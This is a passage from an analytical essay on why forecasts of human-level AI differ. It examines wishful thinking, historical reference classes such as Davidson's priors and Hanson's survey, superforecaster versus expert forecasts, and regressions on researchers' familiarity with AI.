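The abstract's claim that people projected AGI "beyond 20 years" is misleading. About 72% of respondents said AI would never do all jobs as well as humans. Among those who gave a date, the median answer was 11–15 years and the most common was 6–10 years. The question's wording also resembles that of FAOL, for which researchers tend to give late forecasts too.

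Fors Connolly and colleagues then applied latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people who gave similar answers, to five of the yes/no questions. They left out the question about AI doing all jobs because they considered it neither good nor bad. Three groups fitted the data best by their main criterion: optimists (46.7%), ambivalent people (42.2%) and sceptics (11.2%). The table gives the chance that a member of each group expected each scenario.

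| Scenario | Optimists | Ambivalent | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Mass unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Damaged democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |

Optimists had only an 11% chance of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65% for the ambivalent group. The sceptics mostly expected AI to do little good or harm. People with higher education had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics.

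These groups describe outcome optimism. The survey didn't ask about general optimism, although there is a Swedish version of the LOT-R, which *Influence of Gender, Dispositional Optimism, and Coping Strategies on Appearance-Related Distress* used. A generally pessimistic person who has read a lot about medical AI could easily be in the optimistic group. The survey also didn't ask what people wanted, though nearly everyone presumably prefers better medicine to mass unemployment.

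The answers about whether things will happen therefore divide partly along the lines of good and bad. The answers about *when* look different. These are the rank correlations between the dates people gave, where 1 would mean that two scenarios put people in exactly the same order from earliest to latest:

| | Unemployment | Damaged democracy | Living standards | Medicine | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
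| Damaged democracy | 0.59 | | | | |
| Living standards | 0.59 | 0.37 | | | |
| Medicine | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.59 | | |
| All jobs | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.43 | |
| Superintelligence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Every correlation is positive. People who expected better living standards early also tended to expect damage to democracy early (0.37). If wishful thinking were the main reason people's dates differ, this correlation should be negative, because the people most prone to it would put the improvement early and the damage late. The pattern is better explained by differences in how fast people expect AI to change things in general. Some think it will change everything quickly, for good and ill, and others expect the changes to come slowly.

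Wishful thinking may still have some effect. Excluding the neutral question about jobs, the correlations average 0.56 between scenarios of the same kind (both good or both bad) and 0.45 between a good scenario and a bad one. A small amount of wishful thinking would produce a gap like this, but so would overlap between the topics, since better medicine is part of a better standard of living. The correlation between unemployment (bad) and living standards (good) is as high as that of any pair of the same kind.

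An answering habit could also produce the positive correlations. Someone with no real opinion might tick "6–10 years" every time, and this was the most common answer in five of the six scenarios. Fors Connolly and colleagues' data can't separate this habit from a real belief about pace. A future survey could test for it by also asking when some developments unrelated to AI will happen. If those dates correlated just as strongly with the AI dates, the habit would be the more likely explanation.

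The correlations also leave out most of the sample, because people who said "never" gave no date. If answers within each group are independent, as the method assumes, the group percentages imply that only about 13% of respondents (roughly 120 people) expected both better living standards and damaged democracy. With so few people, the margin of error around the 0.37 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.5, so the correlation is probably positive but its size is uncertain.

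This gap could hide wishful thinking. A hopeful person who can't bear the thought of AI damaging democracy may say it will never happen, which leaves them out of the correlation. The card experiments give some reason to suspect this, since wishes affected which outcome people predicted much more than how likely they said that outcome was. So the Swedish results are evidence against a large effect of wishful thinking on dates among people who expect both good and bad changes, but they don't rule out an effect on whether people expect a change at all.

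### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Critics have long accused AI forecasters of predicting that AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the idea goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT. She collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers and compared the dates with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. The two reportedly matched, but nobody kept the data.

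Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim on published predictions of human-level AI. Their database had 95 timeline predictions going back to 1950, and they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of those 55 predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after. They give no figure for what chance would produce, but if the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over 60 years, about 17% would have fallen in that ten-year window. So there is little sign that predictions cluster around the predictor's death.

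AI Impacts checked the claim differently, using a later version of the data. If people expect AI at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old should expect to wait about 50 years and a 70-year-old about 10, so age and expected wait should have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. This second check is useful because a spreadsheet error undermined another result in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, its comparison of experts with non-experts (Grace, 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*).

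A weaker version of the claim is that people expect AI before they die. *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post about the database, describes how this version was checked against 65 predictions. Even if most of them fit, that would be poor evidence of wishful thinking. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", which for him could mean another half century. Forecasters also often put AGI 15 to 25 years away, though Sarma and colleagues say the evidence for this pattern is limited. Anyone under fifty who made such a forecast would fit this version without having thought about death.

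These forecasters were also atypical. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer approached in 2011 and 2012. People who publish a date for AI may differ from those who keep their forecasts private.

The Swedish survey is a newer test with a broader sample. If people predict earlier dates because they hope AI will arrive in time to save them, older people should give earlier dates, especially for medical breakthroughs. The correlation between age and the date for medical breakthroughs was −0.07, which wasn't statistically significant. Older people did give significantly earlier dates for mass unemployment (−0.13) and uncontrollable superintelligence (−0.19), neither of which would help them. The survey's broad time periods could have hidden a small effect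 on the medical dates.

All of these tests concern the wish to avoid death, which human-level AI wouldn't directly grant, as AI Impacts notes. People might want AI for other reasons, such as wealth or the satisfaction of seeing it built, so AI Impacts suggests testing more broadly whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a late-2019 survey of machine-learning researchers who, as a group, gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and were optimistic about its effects on society. These group results don't show whether the more optimistic researchers gave earlier dates. Even if they did, optimism might not be the cause, since people who already expected AI soon may have found reasons to look forward to it.

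## Knowledge of past technological change

Someone who uses history to forecast AI has to decide which past developments AI resembles. Forecasters call these developments a reference class. They work out how long such developments took, or how often they happened, and then adjust for how AI seems different. Two people who know the same history can still make forecasts that are decades apart, because they may choose different reference classes or adjust by different amounts.

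### History as a reason for late dates and for early ones

Many technologies have spread slowly, as electrification did in the earlier example. Knowing this history gives people a reason to forecast a later date only if the milestone includes adoption, which HLMI doesn't.

AI's own history is more relevant to HLMI, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. In 2022, teams of forecasters debated long-run risks in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes many of the reasons they wrote down. On one team, people with early dates extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those with late dates pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had underestimated the difficulties. Another team wrote that AI researchers had a strong record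 of taking on tasks that seemed impossible and achieving them within a decade or two.

The old predictions were also less extreme than their reputation suggests. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) traces the famous ones to their sources. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has many other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face services, so he may not have meant anything like HLMI.

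A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what the field thought than the famous quotations do. Only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Even so, the 59% who expected it by 2022 were too early. But someone who knows only the quotations will think AI forecasters have a worse record than they do, and may overcorrect today's forecasts.

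Some recent forecasts have been more accurate, and others have been too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' predictions for 32 milestones in the 2016 Expert Survey with later events, and judges the predictions about right overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected language models to score much lower on several benchmarks than they later did. So a person's view of whether AI forecasts usually predict progress too early may depend on which decade of forecasts she knows about.

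### How much depends on the reference class

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. He then asks what probability that person should give to AGI in the coming years.

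A traditional method is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success. After *m* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(*m* + 2). Davidson counted 64 years without AGI up to 2020, which gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule also implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, which is implausible for such an ambitious research project.

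Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible chance of success in the first year, *p*, by looking at history. In the version he mostly uses, the chance of success in the next year, after *m* failures, is

1/(1/*p* + *m*)

This falls a little with every failure, because each one is evidence that the problem is hard. To find the chance that the next *n* years all fail too, one multiplies together the chances of failure in each year. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

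(1/*p* + *m* − 1)/(1/*p* + *m* + *n* − 1)

The chance of at least one success is therefore

*n*/(1/*p* + *m* + *n* − 1)

By 2026, 70 years had passed since 1956. The table takes Davidson's values of *p* and applies the formula to the next 20 years.

| Reference class | First-year chance (*p*) | Chance of AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 5% |
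| The same, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 14% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 8% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 9% |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 11% |

The choice of which past developments to compare AI to can therefore nearly triple the estimate. But people who agree on the comparison could still give very different forecasts. The two most different estimates in the table come from the same reference class, the one Davidson considers most relevant. The 11 past successes he lists in science and engineering took a median of 75 years. His optimistic estimate gives a field like AI a 50% chance of success within 50 years. His conservative one gives it 25% within 100 years, partly because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. He also thinks a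 first-year chance as low as 1/3000 is just about defensible for this class, which would reduce the 20-year figure to 0.6%.

Learning about AI's past failures should change the forecasts of people who thought the problem was fairly easy, but hardly affect those of people who always expected it to take centuries. If *p* is 1/50, ignoring the 70 failed years would raise the chance of success within 20 years from 14% to 29%. If *p* is 1/300, the chance would rise only from 5% to 6%. A survey that looked only for an average effect of historical knowledge could miss this difference.

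Forecasters also have to decide what counts as a trial and when to start counting. Davidson's central value of *p* gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if each calendar year is a trial, 8% if the trials are increases in the total work done by AI researchers, and 15% if they are increases in computing power. The last two are higher because he expected both research work and computing power to grow quickly. The starting date can matter even more. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, but technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so counting every year equally is misleading. Doing so reduces the chance by 2036 from 12% to 0.23% when *p* is 1/50. When Davidson instead weighted each year by an estimate of its technological progress, all the millennia before 1956 counted for only about 139 modern years.

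Davidson's overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. These figures are lower than most AI researchers' forecasts. Even with *p* at 1/50, the formula doesn't give AGI a 50% chance until about 119 years from now, whereas the 2023 Expert Survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Most of this gap presumably comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately leaves out, such as how capable today's systems are and how fast they're improving. He offers his result as a starting point for people to update, and someone who finds the recent evidence overwhelming might give an early date whichever reference class she started with.

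Few people probably reason from history as explicitly as the formula describes. But a team in the 2022 tournament cited Davidson's results among its reasons, so his choice of reference classes has influenced at least some discussions of timelines.

### Extrapolating from what researchers have seen

The economist Robin Hanson, who used to be an AI researcher, bases his forecast on past progress in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012), he asked people who had worked in an area of AI for twenty years how far that area had moved towards human-level ability in that time, as a share of the total distance. His own guess was 5–10%, and the first few people he asked roughly agreed. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe many centuries.

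Hanson kept asking researchers he met at conferences and other events until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists their answers, which range from less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand to 20% for natural language processing. A few answers didn't fit the question, because the researchers thought computers had passed human level in their subfield twenty years earlier. Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years before, to keep researchers from picking out the areas that had gone well in hindsight.

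AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converts the answers into dates. If someone said in 2012 that her field had come 5% of the way in 20 years, the whole distance would take 400 years at that rate, leaving 380 years from 2012, or 372 from 2020. The median for Hanson's group was also 372 years from 2020, or 2392.

People asked directly when human-level AI will arrive give much earlier dates. Grace (2015) noted this mismatch in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* and suggested that Hanson's small sample might have happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress. Grace also suggested that asking about the past may produce later dates than asking about the future, in which case thinking about history might correct a bias towards early dates.

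The 2016 Expert Survey also asked researchers how far their area had come since they started working in it. AI Impacts used 107 of the answers and got a median wait of 36 years from 2020, the same as the median from the survey's direct question about a 50% chance of HLMI. So asking about past progress doesn't always lead to late dates, and something else about Hanson's group must explain much of the difference.

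Part of the explanation seems to be how long people had been in the field:

| Time in the subfield | Respondents | Median implied wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

The last row is a subset of the one above it, and eight people are too few for a reliable median. Still, the difference between newer and more experienced researchers is large. It could arise even if both groups agree about the field's history, because they may be extrapolating from different parts of it. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance to human level in fifteen years and another 15% in the next five. A researcher who was there for all twenty years saw an average of 1 percentage point of progress a year, which implies another 80 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago saw 3 points a year, which implies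 about 27.

Two-thirds of the respondents said that progress in their area was speeding up, which fits this explanation. Newer researchers may also overestimate the importance of what they've seen. If progress continues to accelerate, both groups' implied dates are too late. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year is tiny compared with its final size for most of its history. Savings that grow by 10% a year, for example, take about 24 years to go from a tenth of a target to the whole of it, however long the first tenth took.

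AI Impacts calculated these dates from the researchers' answers, and the researchers might not accept them. The experienced researchers may well expect the recent speed-up to continue and give a much earlier date if asked. They also know more about AI in other ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having seen more history from the effect of familiarity with AI.

### People who interpret the same history differently

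Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly about how technology has changed in the past and will change in future, and much less about the technical details of AI. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who think AI will soon have a profound effect on society, and "skeptics", who doubt it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long argued about the course of technological progress. Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but thinks that each new technology builds on the last and grows faster, so progress as a whole is exponential. Modis thinks that overall progress also follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken its steep middle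 for endless acceleration. Kurzweil thinks they disagree only about how long the curve will take to level off.

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so it is hard to tell from the data which curve progress is following. Extrapolating from either curve has led to bad predictions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had extrapolated from the growth of coal mining, expected progress to become almost infinitely fast by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

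Kurzweil took much of his historical data from Modis, so the two men knew much of the same history, but they disagreed about what sort of curve to draw through it. If their case is typical, a test of historical knowledge would be a poor predictor of people's forecasts, and asking whether they expect progress to speed up or level off would be a much better one. But that expectation is already close to a timeline forecast, so finding that people who expect rapid technological progress also expect transformative AI soon wouldn't explain much.

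Fisher and Severini make their case by reading well-known authors and sorting them into groups they call "stylized". They didn't survey anybody or measure what anyone knew about history. Their examples show that some prominent people argue about AI in this way, but can't show how much of the variation in forecasts this explains, or whether the view of history came before the forecast. Someone may find Kurzweil's curves convincing because she already expects AGI soon, perhaps because of her work in AI.

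Some of the disputes they describe aren't about history. One of their three main questions is whether intelligence without biology is possible, which belongs to the philosophy of mind. They also report the economist Daron Acemoglu's doubt that AI trained on human behaviour will do better than humans at tasks where good results are hard to measure. That is a claim about how AI systems learn that experiments could test.

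Other disputes do seem to depend on history. Fisher and Severini cite work by Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each advance takes more effort than the last. Someone who knows this might expect AI progress to slow as the easy ideas run out, or might expect AI to do so much of the research that progress speeds up anyway.

### Superforecasters compared with AI experts

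Superforecasters have a lot of practice using base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened. If thinking about history makes people give later dates for transformative AI, we might expect superforecasters to give later dates than AI experts.

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts, who made individual forecasts, then worked in teams and revised them over four months. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive written reasons. One question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a classic Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar calls such a system "advanced AI", although it's much easier to achieve than HLMI.

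| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for advanced AI (2022 tournament) | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 (2022 tournament) | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 (survey after the tournament) | 13% | 25% |
| Median date for AGI if it arrives before 2100 (2026 panel) | 2047 | 2050 |

The 14-year difference in the first row comes from small groups, at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts. Many of the experts specialised in other risks, such as nuclear war. The nine who specialised in AI also had a median of 2046. The survey after the tournament had more respondents (78 superforecasters and 59 experts), and the superforecasters again thought AGI less likely.

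By spring 2026 the difference had disappeared or reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 20 April and 11 May, and the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The superforecasters also expected AI to reach an 80% success rate sooner, in 2028 rather than 2030, on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The two surveys used different definitions and had mostly different respondents, and a three-year difference between medians could easily be due to chance. But if practice with base rates reliably led to later forecasts, the superforecasters should have given later dates than the experts in 2026 as well.

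Even a consistent difference between superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts would reveal little about the effect of historical knowledge. Superforecasters earned the title mainly by predicting geopolitical and economic events over short periods, which doesn't require knowing how long technological changes such as electrification took. AI experts may know the history of AI better. The groups also differ in their familiarity with AI, their skill with probabilities and their reasons for taking part, any of which could affect their dates. A more basic problem is that using base rates is a habit of reasoning, which people can have without knowing much history and can lack even if they know a great deal.

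Similar forecasts can also rest on different reasoning. In earlier rounds of the panel, the two groups usually expected similar amounts of progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found deep disagreements in people's written reasons. For example, some saw the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected better AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically.

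There is also little sign that superforecasters' habits made them more accurate about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 of the 2022 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Base rates from slower periods might have misled the superforecasters, or they might have known less about AI. Underestimating three years of benchmark scores also doesn't show that a forecast date of 2060 is wrong.

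### Testing historical knowledge directly

A direct test would score people's answers to questions about historical facts, such as how long electric power took to raise productivity after factories began to adopt it, or what share of computer scientists in 1972 expected human-level AI within twenty years. It would need questions about rapid advances as well as delays and failures, so that someone who thinks technology always disappoints couldn't get a high score by guessing. It should also cover the history of AI separately from that of other technologies, because AI researchers will probably do well on AI history whether or not they know anything about other technologies.

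The survey would then ask which past developments AI most resembles and what the person concludes from them. Kurzweil and Modis might get the same score on the facts but give very different answers here. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question, using a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and a 24% chance that it would be comparable to a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures. However, this question measures how large an impact people expect AI to have, and someone could choose electricity without knowing how it spread.

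To test whether knowledge of past technological change affects forecasts, researchers should ask each person for the probabilities that HLMI will exist and that AI will have transformed the economy by the same fixed year. If knowing about slow adoption matters, people who know more about it should report a bigger gap between the two probabilities. General pessimism about technology would probably lower both. Because each person answers both questions, habits such as always giving low probabilities largely cancel out in the comparison.

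The effect of knowing about AI's past is harder to predict, because that history supports both early and late dates. Knowing it might make confident people on both sides less sure and leave the average unchanged. Researchers should check whether knowledgeable people's forecasts are closer together, as well as whether they're earlier or later. They should also ask half the respondents the history questions after they forecast, since a quiz about failed predictions could change the answers that follow it.

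AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, last updated in 2024) lists 20 surveys going back to 1972 and describes none of them as testing what respondents knew about history. Other surveys may have done so. The closest are Hanson's survey and the 2016 Expert Survey, which both asked researchers how far their own subfields had come. Those answers are opinions about progress, and they can't be scored for accuracy because there's no agreed measure of the distance to human-level AI.

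## Familiarity with AI

People can become familiar with AI in different ways, such as by using it or researching it, and what they learn could move their forecasts in different directions. An office worker might use a chatbot all day without knowing how it was trained, while a professor who has published on machine learning for thirty years might hardly ever use one. A survey that measures only one kind of familiarity may therefore provide little information about the others.

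### What familiarity could teach a forecaster

Using AI could make a person's forecast earlier or later, probably depending on what they expected beforehand. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may still expect AI to write clumsy essays, and a week with a current coding agent could bring her HLMI forecast forward by years. But regular users also see AI systems make up facts and lose track of long tasks, which could push their forecasts back. Frequency of use is also a crude measure of familiarity, since someone who tidies up emails with a free chatbot every day may know less about the best systems than someone who spent one afternoon with an expensive one.

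Technical knowledge may reveal obstacles that users never see, such as how much data a robot needs to learn a simple physical job, but it may also lead people to dismiss obstacles that others assume exist. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked AI researchers and US adults whether AI would need subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel, to do various tasks as well as a skilled human. Of those who gave an opinion, 62% of the public and 37% of researchers thought AI would need it to write a complex book. For working as a therapist, the figures were 73% and 46%. Anyone who believes that writing a complex book requires subjective experience, and that machines will never have it, can't consistently expect HLMI, because HLMI includes every task. Technical knowledge could therefore lead someone to forecast an earlier date by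 changing their view of what the tasks require.

The quickest way to measure knowledge is to ask people to rate their own, but their ratings partly reflect confidence. In the Swedish survey, people who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to give slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence (a correlation of 0.14). Their knowledge could explain this, or whatever else makes people rate themselves highly. A test could instead ask questions with known answers, such as whether any current system can do a particular task, though researchers would have to rewrite the questions every few months as the answers changed. They should also score knowledge of what AI can do separately from knowledge of how it works, because the two could shift forecasts in opposite directions.

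Years in the field and citations are easier to count, but each reflects several things. A researcher with a long career has seen more hard problems than a newcomer, and has seen more of them solved. She is also older and may have trained before today's methods existed. A highly cited researcher may hear about new results before others, which could lead her to expect transformative AI sooner if the results are impressive. But her citations may come from work unrelated to the most capable systems.

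People can also be familiar with the arguments about AI risk. One common argument is that AI will speed up AI research, which is a reason to expect HLMI sooner. Someone who knows the arguments well may instead expect accidents or new laws to slow progress, although the Expert Survey asks respondents to assume, when forecasting HLMI, that science continues without major disruption.

### Experience, citations and education in the Expert Survey

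Grace and colleagues split respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey into four groups by time in the field, and separately into four groups by number of citations, then compared the groups' averaged probability curves for HLMI. Neither time in the field nor citations had a significant effect. They don't report effect sizes, and the samples were small. Of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question, the comparison by time in the field included 208 and the comparison by citations included 229.

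The 2023 result for time in the field is compatible with the much later dates for experienced researchers in the 2016 round, because the two used different methods. AI Impacts calculated the 2016 dates from past progress, while the 2023 comparison used dates that people gave directly.

Where people took their first degree did make a significant difference. The 11-year gap mentioned earlier comes from this comparison, which had 1,609 respondents, 624 of whom had studied in Asia. In the 2016 and 2022 rounds, people with first degrees from Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. The 2024 round offers another chance to look for all these differences.

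The country of someone's first degree could be related to what they have learned about AI or to the colleagues they talk to, though it isn't a measure of familiarity. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher median probabilities than those who had studied in North America to both extremely good outcomes from HLMI (15% compared with 10%) and human extinction from AI (10% compared with 5%).

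Specialty seems to matter little for HLMI. The 50% dates of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed by about three months from those of people who had published only at the survey's other venues. For FAOL the difference was about six years, which is small for a date nearly a century away.

Working in AI also doesn't mean that someone has thought much about when HLMI will arrive. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given this "a great deal" of thought. They may not know much about their colleagues' forecasts either. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", although the dates they gave varied enormously. Many respondents may therefore not have drawn on their years of technical experience to form a considered forecast.

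Grace and colleagues also asked how much people had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, which is the closest the survey comes to measuring familiarity with arguments about AI risk. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction from AI, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about the subject may make people worry, but worry may also lead people to think about it. Their results for "extremely bad" outcomes are harder to use. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance, but in another, the median for people who had "thought more" was 5%. These figures can't both be right if the tables describe the same people. All of these forecasts are about how AI will turn out, so they don't show whether thinking about risk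 changes when people expect transformative AI to arrive.

### Regressions from 2019

Comparing one trait at a time can mislead, because experienced researchers also tend to be older and to have more citations. Zhang and colleagues used regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. Their data came from 289 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, most of whom answered in September and October 2019. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, which is less strict than the Expert Survey's definition of HLMI.

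The outcome was the natural logarithm of the number of years until a respondent gave this milestone a 50% chance. The model therefore estimates percentage differences in the wait instead of differences in years. If a trait has a coefficient *b*, an increase of one unit in the trait multiplies the expected wait by

e^*b*

so a coefficient of −0.5 means a wait about 39% shorter, and one of 0.5 means a wait about 65% longer.

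Zhang and colleagues fitted three models. Model 1 used demographic traits, Model 2 used work and knowledge, and Model 3 used all of these plus the version of the question and whether the respondent expected the technology to be good for humanity. The table gives the main coefficients, with robust standard errors, which allow some groups' answers to vary more than others', in brackets. An asterisk marks results that were significant at the 5% level before any correction for multiple tests.

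| Predictor | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities version of the question | | | −0.570 (0.195)* |
| First degree in Asia, compared with North America | −0.472 (0.229)* | | −0.495 (0.230)* |
| First degree in Europe, compared with North America | −0.207 (0.273) | | −0.160 (0.264) |
| Female or other gender | −0.369 (0.270) | | −0.373 (0.290) |
| Years since first degree | −0.089 (0.077) | | −0.070 (0.087) |
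| Citations (logarithm) | | 0.046 (0.106) | 0.084 (0.113) |
| Works in academia | | 0.087 (0.174) | 0.176 (0.177) |
| Familiarity with AI safety | | 0.140 (0.107) | 0.145 (0.107) |
| Expects a good effect on humanity | | | −0.028 (0.123) |

None of the measures of familiarity had a statistically significant effect. If anything, people who knew more about AI safety gave slightly later dates. In Model 2, each extra unit of familiarity was associated with a predicted wait about 15% longer, with a margin of error from 7% shorter to 42% longer. In Model 3, academics predicted waits about 19% longer than other researchers did (16% shorter to 69% longer). These estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects large enough to matter.

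The last row tests an idea from the discussion of wishful thinking, that people who expect advanced AI to be good for humanity also expect it sooner. Each extra unit of optimism about the outcome was associated with an expected wait about 3% shorter, with a margin of error from 24% shorter to 24% longer. This is some evidence against a strong link among AI researchers, though it did not directly test general optimism.

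Researchers with first degrees from Asia again gave earlier dates, and the coefficient hardly changed between Model 1 and Model 3. Differences in citations, workplace, knowledge of AI safety or hopes for the outcome therefore don't seem to explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues describe these researchers' timelines as 49% shorter, and those of people who got the fixed-probabilities version of the question as 57% shorter, but they seem to have read the coefficients as percentages. Converting them properly gives about 38% or 39% for Asia, depending on the model, and 43% for the fixed-probabilities version. They also write that only the version of the question was significant in Model 3, although their table marks Asia as significant too.

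Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these results to mention that none would remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Model 3 has 16 predictors, including ones for missing answers. Even if none had any real effect, and assuming the tests were independent, there would be about a 56% chance of at least one significant result. In Model 2, the only significant predictor was a marker for people with no answer to the question about AI safety, who gave waits about 41% shorter for no obvious reason.

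Holm's correction accounts for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. If it were applied to Model 3 alone, the strongest result would need a *p*-value below about 0.003, and the effect of the question's version just misses at roughly 0.004. Yet the version almost certainly affects the answers, because Zhang and colleagues assigned it at random and the Expert Survey has repeatedly found the same effect. The gap for Asian degrees has also reappeared in other surveys. A result that fails the correction may still be real, and with only 289 people and so many predictors, the study would have missed many real effects.

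To help show how familiarity might affect forecasts, we can look at what Zhang and colleagues found when they asked each researcher about three nearer milestones, such as AI writing a bestselling novel or folding laundry as well as a shop worker. If people based their forecasts of human-level AI on how capable they thought current systems were, those who expected the nearer milestones early should have expected human-level AI early too. The two sets of forecasts were not significantly related (*p* = 0.70). At least in 2019, researchers seem to have formed their long-range forecasts in some other way, or answered too inconsistently for a relationship to show.

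Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and their statistical models don't include how often respondents used AI. The systems those researchers knew were far weaker than today's, so familiarity could have a different effect now.

### Forecasts of AI with subjective experience

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about when an AI system would first have subjective experience. They ran exploratory regressions to see whether AI use, age, gender, political views and religiosity predicted answers to key questions. They hadn't chosen this set of traits in advance, and they report the results only in a supplement. Such regressions can suggest links between AI use and forecasts, but other researchers would need to confirm those links with new data.

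Even a confirmed link with forecasts of subjective experience wouldn't necessarily apply to forecasts of transformative AI, because the milestones are so different. A machine could do every job better than people without feeling anything, or feel pain and still be useless at most jobs. Daily chatbot use could also affect the two kinds of forecast differently. A chatbot that talks fluently about its feelings may persuade some users that it has them, without changing their minds about when AI will be able to run a factory.

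The study also shows that people with very different technical knowledge can give similar dates. Among those who were asked to name the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AI having experiences, the median answer was 2050 for both researchers and the public. The researchers gave a median probability of 10% that this would never happen, compared with 25% for the public. But knowing how to build AI may be little help in deciding whether it can have experiences, so technical knowledge might matter more in forecasts of a milestone such as HLMI.

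### Why an effect might not show up

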